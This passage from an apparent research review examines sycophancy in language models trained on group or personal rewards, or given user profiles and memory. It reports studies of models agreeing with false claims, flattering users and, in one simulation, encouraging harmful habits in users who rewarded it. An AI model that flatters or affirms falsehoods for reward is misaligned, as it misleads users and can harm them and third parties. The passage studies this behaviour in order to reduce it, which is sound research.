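Recent work mostly tries to make group rewards fairer, more stable or less compute-intensive. *MPO* (2025) argues that training against several competing rewards is unstable and takes a lot of compute, and proposes mixing preferences in a later processing step. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) learns features common to the groups' rewards, because different groups often share values. That could help a small group that has too little data of its own to fit a good reward.

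*APPA* (2026) adapts the weight of each group during training and reports both the average score across groups and the lowest. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) derives worst-case guarantees for people's welfare and allows members of a group to differ from one another. All these methods measure success by how well a model satisfies the preferences people express, so a model that flattered a group who consistently chose flattery would count as a success.

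A separate reward for accuracy can prevent this. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated 75 social groups with different style preferences and trained a small Qwen model to serve them. Their reward combines correctness with how well an answer matches the group's preferred style, and subtracts a penalty when one group's answers are more or less accurate than the average. Their training objective also gives extra weight to groups that are doing badly, but doesn't consider only the worst-off group, as a max-min rule does.

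On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, average accuracy rose from 67 to 80 per cent when users hadn't specified a style, and from 60 to 79 per cent in the group with the least accurate answers. The match with users' preferred style improved from 41 to 55 per cent. Imitating good answers alone did almost as well on all three measures, so the more elaborate parts of the method added little on this test. They helped more on a test of social stereotypes, where removing the extra weight for struggling groups cut the lowest group's accuracy from 77 to 61 per cent.

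These tests don't measure sycophancy, because the users don't press the model to accept a false claim. They also use simulated people and have another model judge style. But they suggest that a model can learn to adapt its manner to different people while becoming more accurate for all of them.

### Personalisation through profiles and memory

Many chatbots already adapt to individuals without separate rewards, by adding a user profile or earlier conversations to the text the model reads. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect on 14 models by testing 3,298 messages with and without extra context. The messages came from made-up users and were designed to draw inappropriate agreement from the models.

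| Context before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of that user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about maths and science | −1.45 |

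The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase didn't come from the mere presence of a profile. Personal conversation had an effect even when it came from a different user, which suggests that a social setting may itself encourage agreement.

The user's apparent openness to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Without any added context, models agreed inappropriately 34.2 per cent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent with those who seemed most open. A model can therefore respond to signs that a user wants agreement even when it has no stored information about that user.

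Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, also found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement. Contexts that revealed more about a user led models to mirror that person's perspective more. But memory profiles didn't make Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, perhaps because it was bad at building them, and user context didn't increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1. Stored memories also create new opportunities for error, such as when a chatbot confirms a shared memory that its records don't contain, which *OP-Bench* (2026) counts as sycophancy.

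Neither set of results shows that susceptibility to flattery varied with a user's profile. The models responded to the information they were given about a user, and the made-up users in Bhattacharjee's tests had never rated an answer. A sparse or inaccurate profile in a real product might have a smaller effect than a tidy paragraph placed just before the question.

### Training on personal rewards

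Adding a profile leaves the reward unchanged, so the model relies on what it already learned about such information. Training on personal rewards changes what the model is optimized for with each user, so it could have a much larger effect. The closest to a direct test is the simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to encourage harmful habits only in users who rewarded it for this. No published experiment seems to have fitted rewards to individual real people, trained a language model on those rewards and measured how often it agreed with false claims.

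Researchers who build personal rewards see risks in them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) warns that adapting a model to each user could reinforce the user's existing views through sycophancy. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward fitted only to someone's past feedback could amplify their more extreme preferences. It adds that a model can exploit such a reward more easily because the reward is based on so little data.

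Mixing personal and pooled rewards would give limited protection. In the pool where a fifth of raters are susceptible, giving the personal reward 10 per cent of the weight would raise agreement with susceptible users from 27 to 63 per cent. Their preference is strong enough that a tenth of it outweighs the pooled reward.

*Reward Features* uses the personal reward only to choose among answers that an ordinary model has already written. This limits sycophancy most when the ordinary model seldom writes agreeing answers. With a reward that favours any agreeing answer, choosing the best of four raised agreement from 30 to 76 per cent in the earlier example, but it would raise 1 per cent to only 4 per cent.

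*One Adapts to Any* suggests using a shared safety model to filter or constrain what personal rewards can produce. Such a filter could remove agreement with false claims no matter how much a user liked being agreed with, but it would need the same reliable detector as the agreement penalty.

A direct test could give each participant three unlabeled models: one trained on their own reward, one on a stranger's and one on the pooled reward. If only training on the participant's own reward increased the model's agreement with their false claims, and mainly for people who had tested as susceptible, that would be strong evidence that personal rewards exploit individual differences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses a related design, comparing five versions of a dataset that each resolve raters' disagreements differently. Researchers could build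 similar versions from mixed pairs.

### Whether to flatter people who want it

Some people may sincerely want a flattering chatbot, and a company needs a good reason to refuse them. Someone who asks for encouragement before a job interview isn't making a mistake. *Reward Features* points out that rewards based on average preferences exclude people with unusual ones, and that personal rewards could represent them better. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, a small majority chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying two alternatives. Compared with people who used a neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one for three weeks felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful.

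The opposing argument is that what people choose in the moment can differ from what they would endorse on reflection. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, argues that validation immediately satisfies users with inflated opinions of themselves, but honest feedback would serve them better in the long run.

Ibrahim's results lend this some support. After three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but they didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate study, 228 people valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from people close to them than from AI, yet these were the kinds of support the sycophantic chatbot provided best.

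This is only weak evidence that people would reject flattery on reflection. The drop in satisfaction was small, and different people took part in the two studies. Nobody asked those who preferred the sycophantic chatbot whether they would still choose it if they knew about the drop.

*The Granularity Gap* also describes a cycle in which affirmation inflates users' self-image and leads them to return for more. In Ibrahim's study, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. But when comparing themselves with the average person, they didn't rate themselves significantly higher than users of the neutral chatbot did. This is evidence against a rapid cycle in most people, although a few vulnerable users could still experience one.

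Deciding what users would want on reflection also gives developers a lot of power. A company that overrides people's choices for their own good may be imposing its own taste. Asking users directly reduces this problem. Someone who turns on an encouraging style in the settings has made a more deliberate choice than someone who clicks a heart during an emotional conversation. Fogg and Nass also found that people can still enjoy praise when they know it is automatic.

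However, someone can want encouragement without wanting false information. A user who has always rewarded agreement presumably still wants to know if two medicines are dangerous together. Agreement can also harm people who never consented to it, such as the other person in a quarrel when a chatbot takes the user's side. These are reasons to let personal rewards influence tone and style but not which claims the model treats as true.

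### Separate rewards as a diagnostic

A developer can also fit separate rewards to find out how raters differ, then train on a single one. Distributional preference learning gives a rough overall measure, r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers themselves rather than from hidden disagreement. For one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on choices about helpfulness and 0.77 on choices about harmlessness. It was 0.53 when Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed the two, so it detected a disagreement they knew was there.

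The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same data, so a single r² value is hard to interpret without a comparison. The method also treats every inconsistency as hidden disagreement, so one indecisive rater can look like two raters with opposite views. A developer needs several choices from each identified rater to tell these cases apart.

With that information, the developer can calculate the reward gap under several rules before training anything. If averaging, pooling and following the median rater all give about the same positive gap, raters probably share the bias, and separate rewards would do little to reduce it. If the gaps are very different, as in the examples above, differences between raters matter and the developer has to decide whose preferences should count.

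Gordon's system would make this more precise, because it finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. In the pool where a fifth of raters are susceptible, a jury with one susceptible member favours correction by 0.21 points. Replacing one more ordinary member with a susceptible one makes the jury favour agreement by 0.08 points. Running the same search on a real preference dataset would show how many raters a developer would have to replace before the reward stopped favouring agreement.
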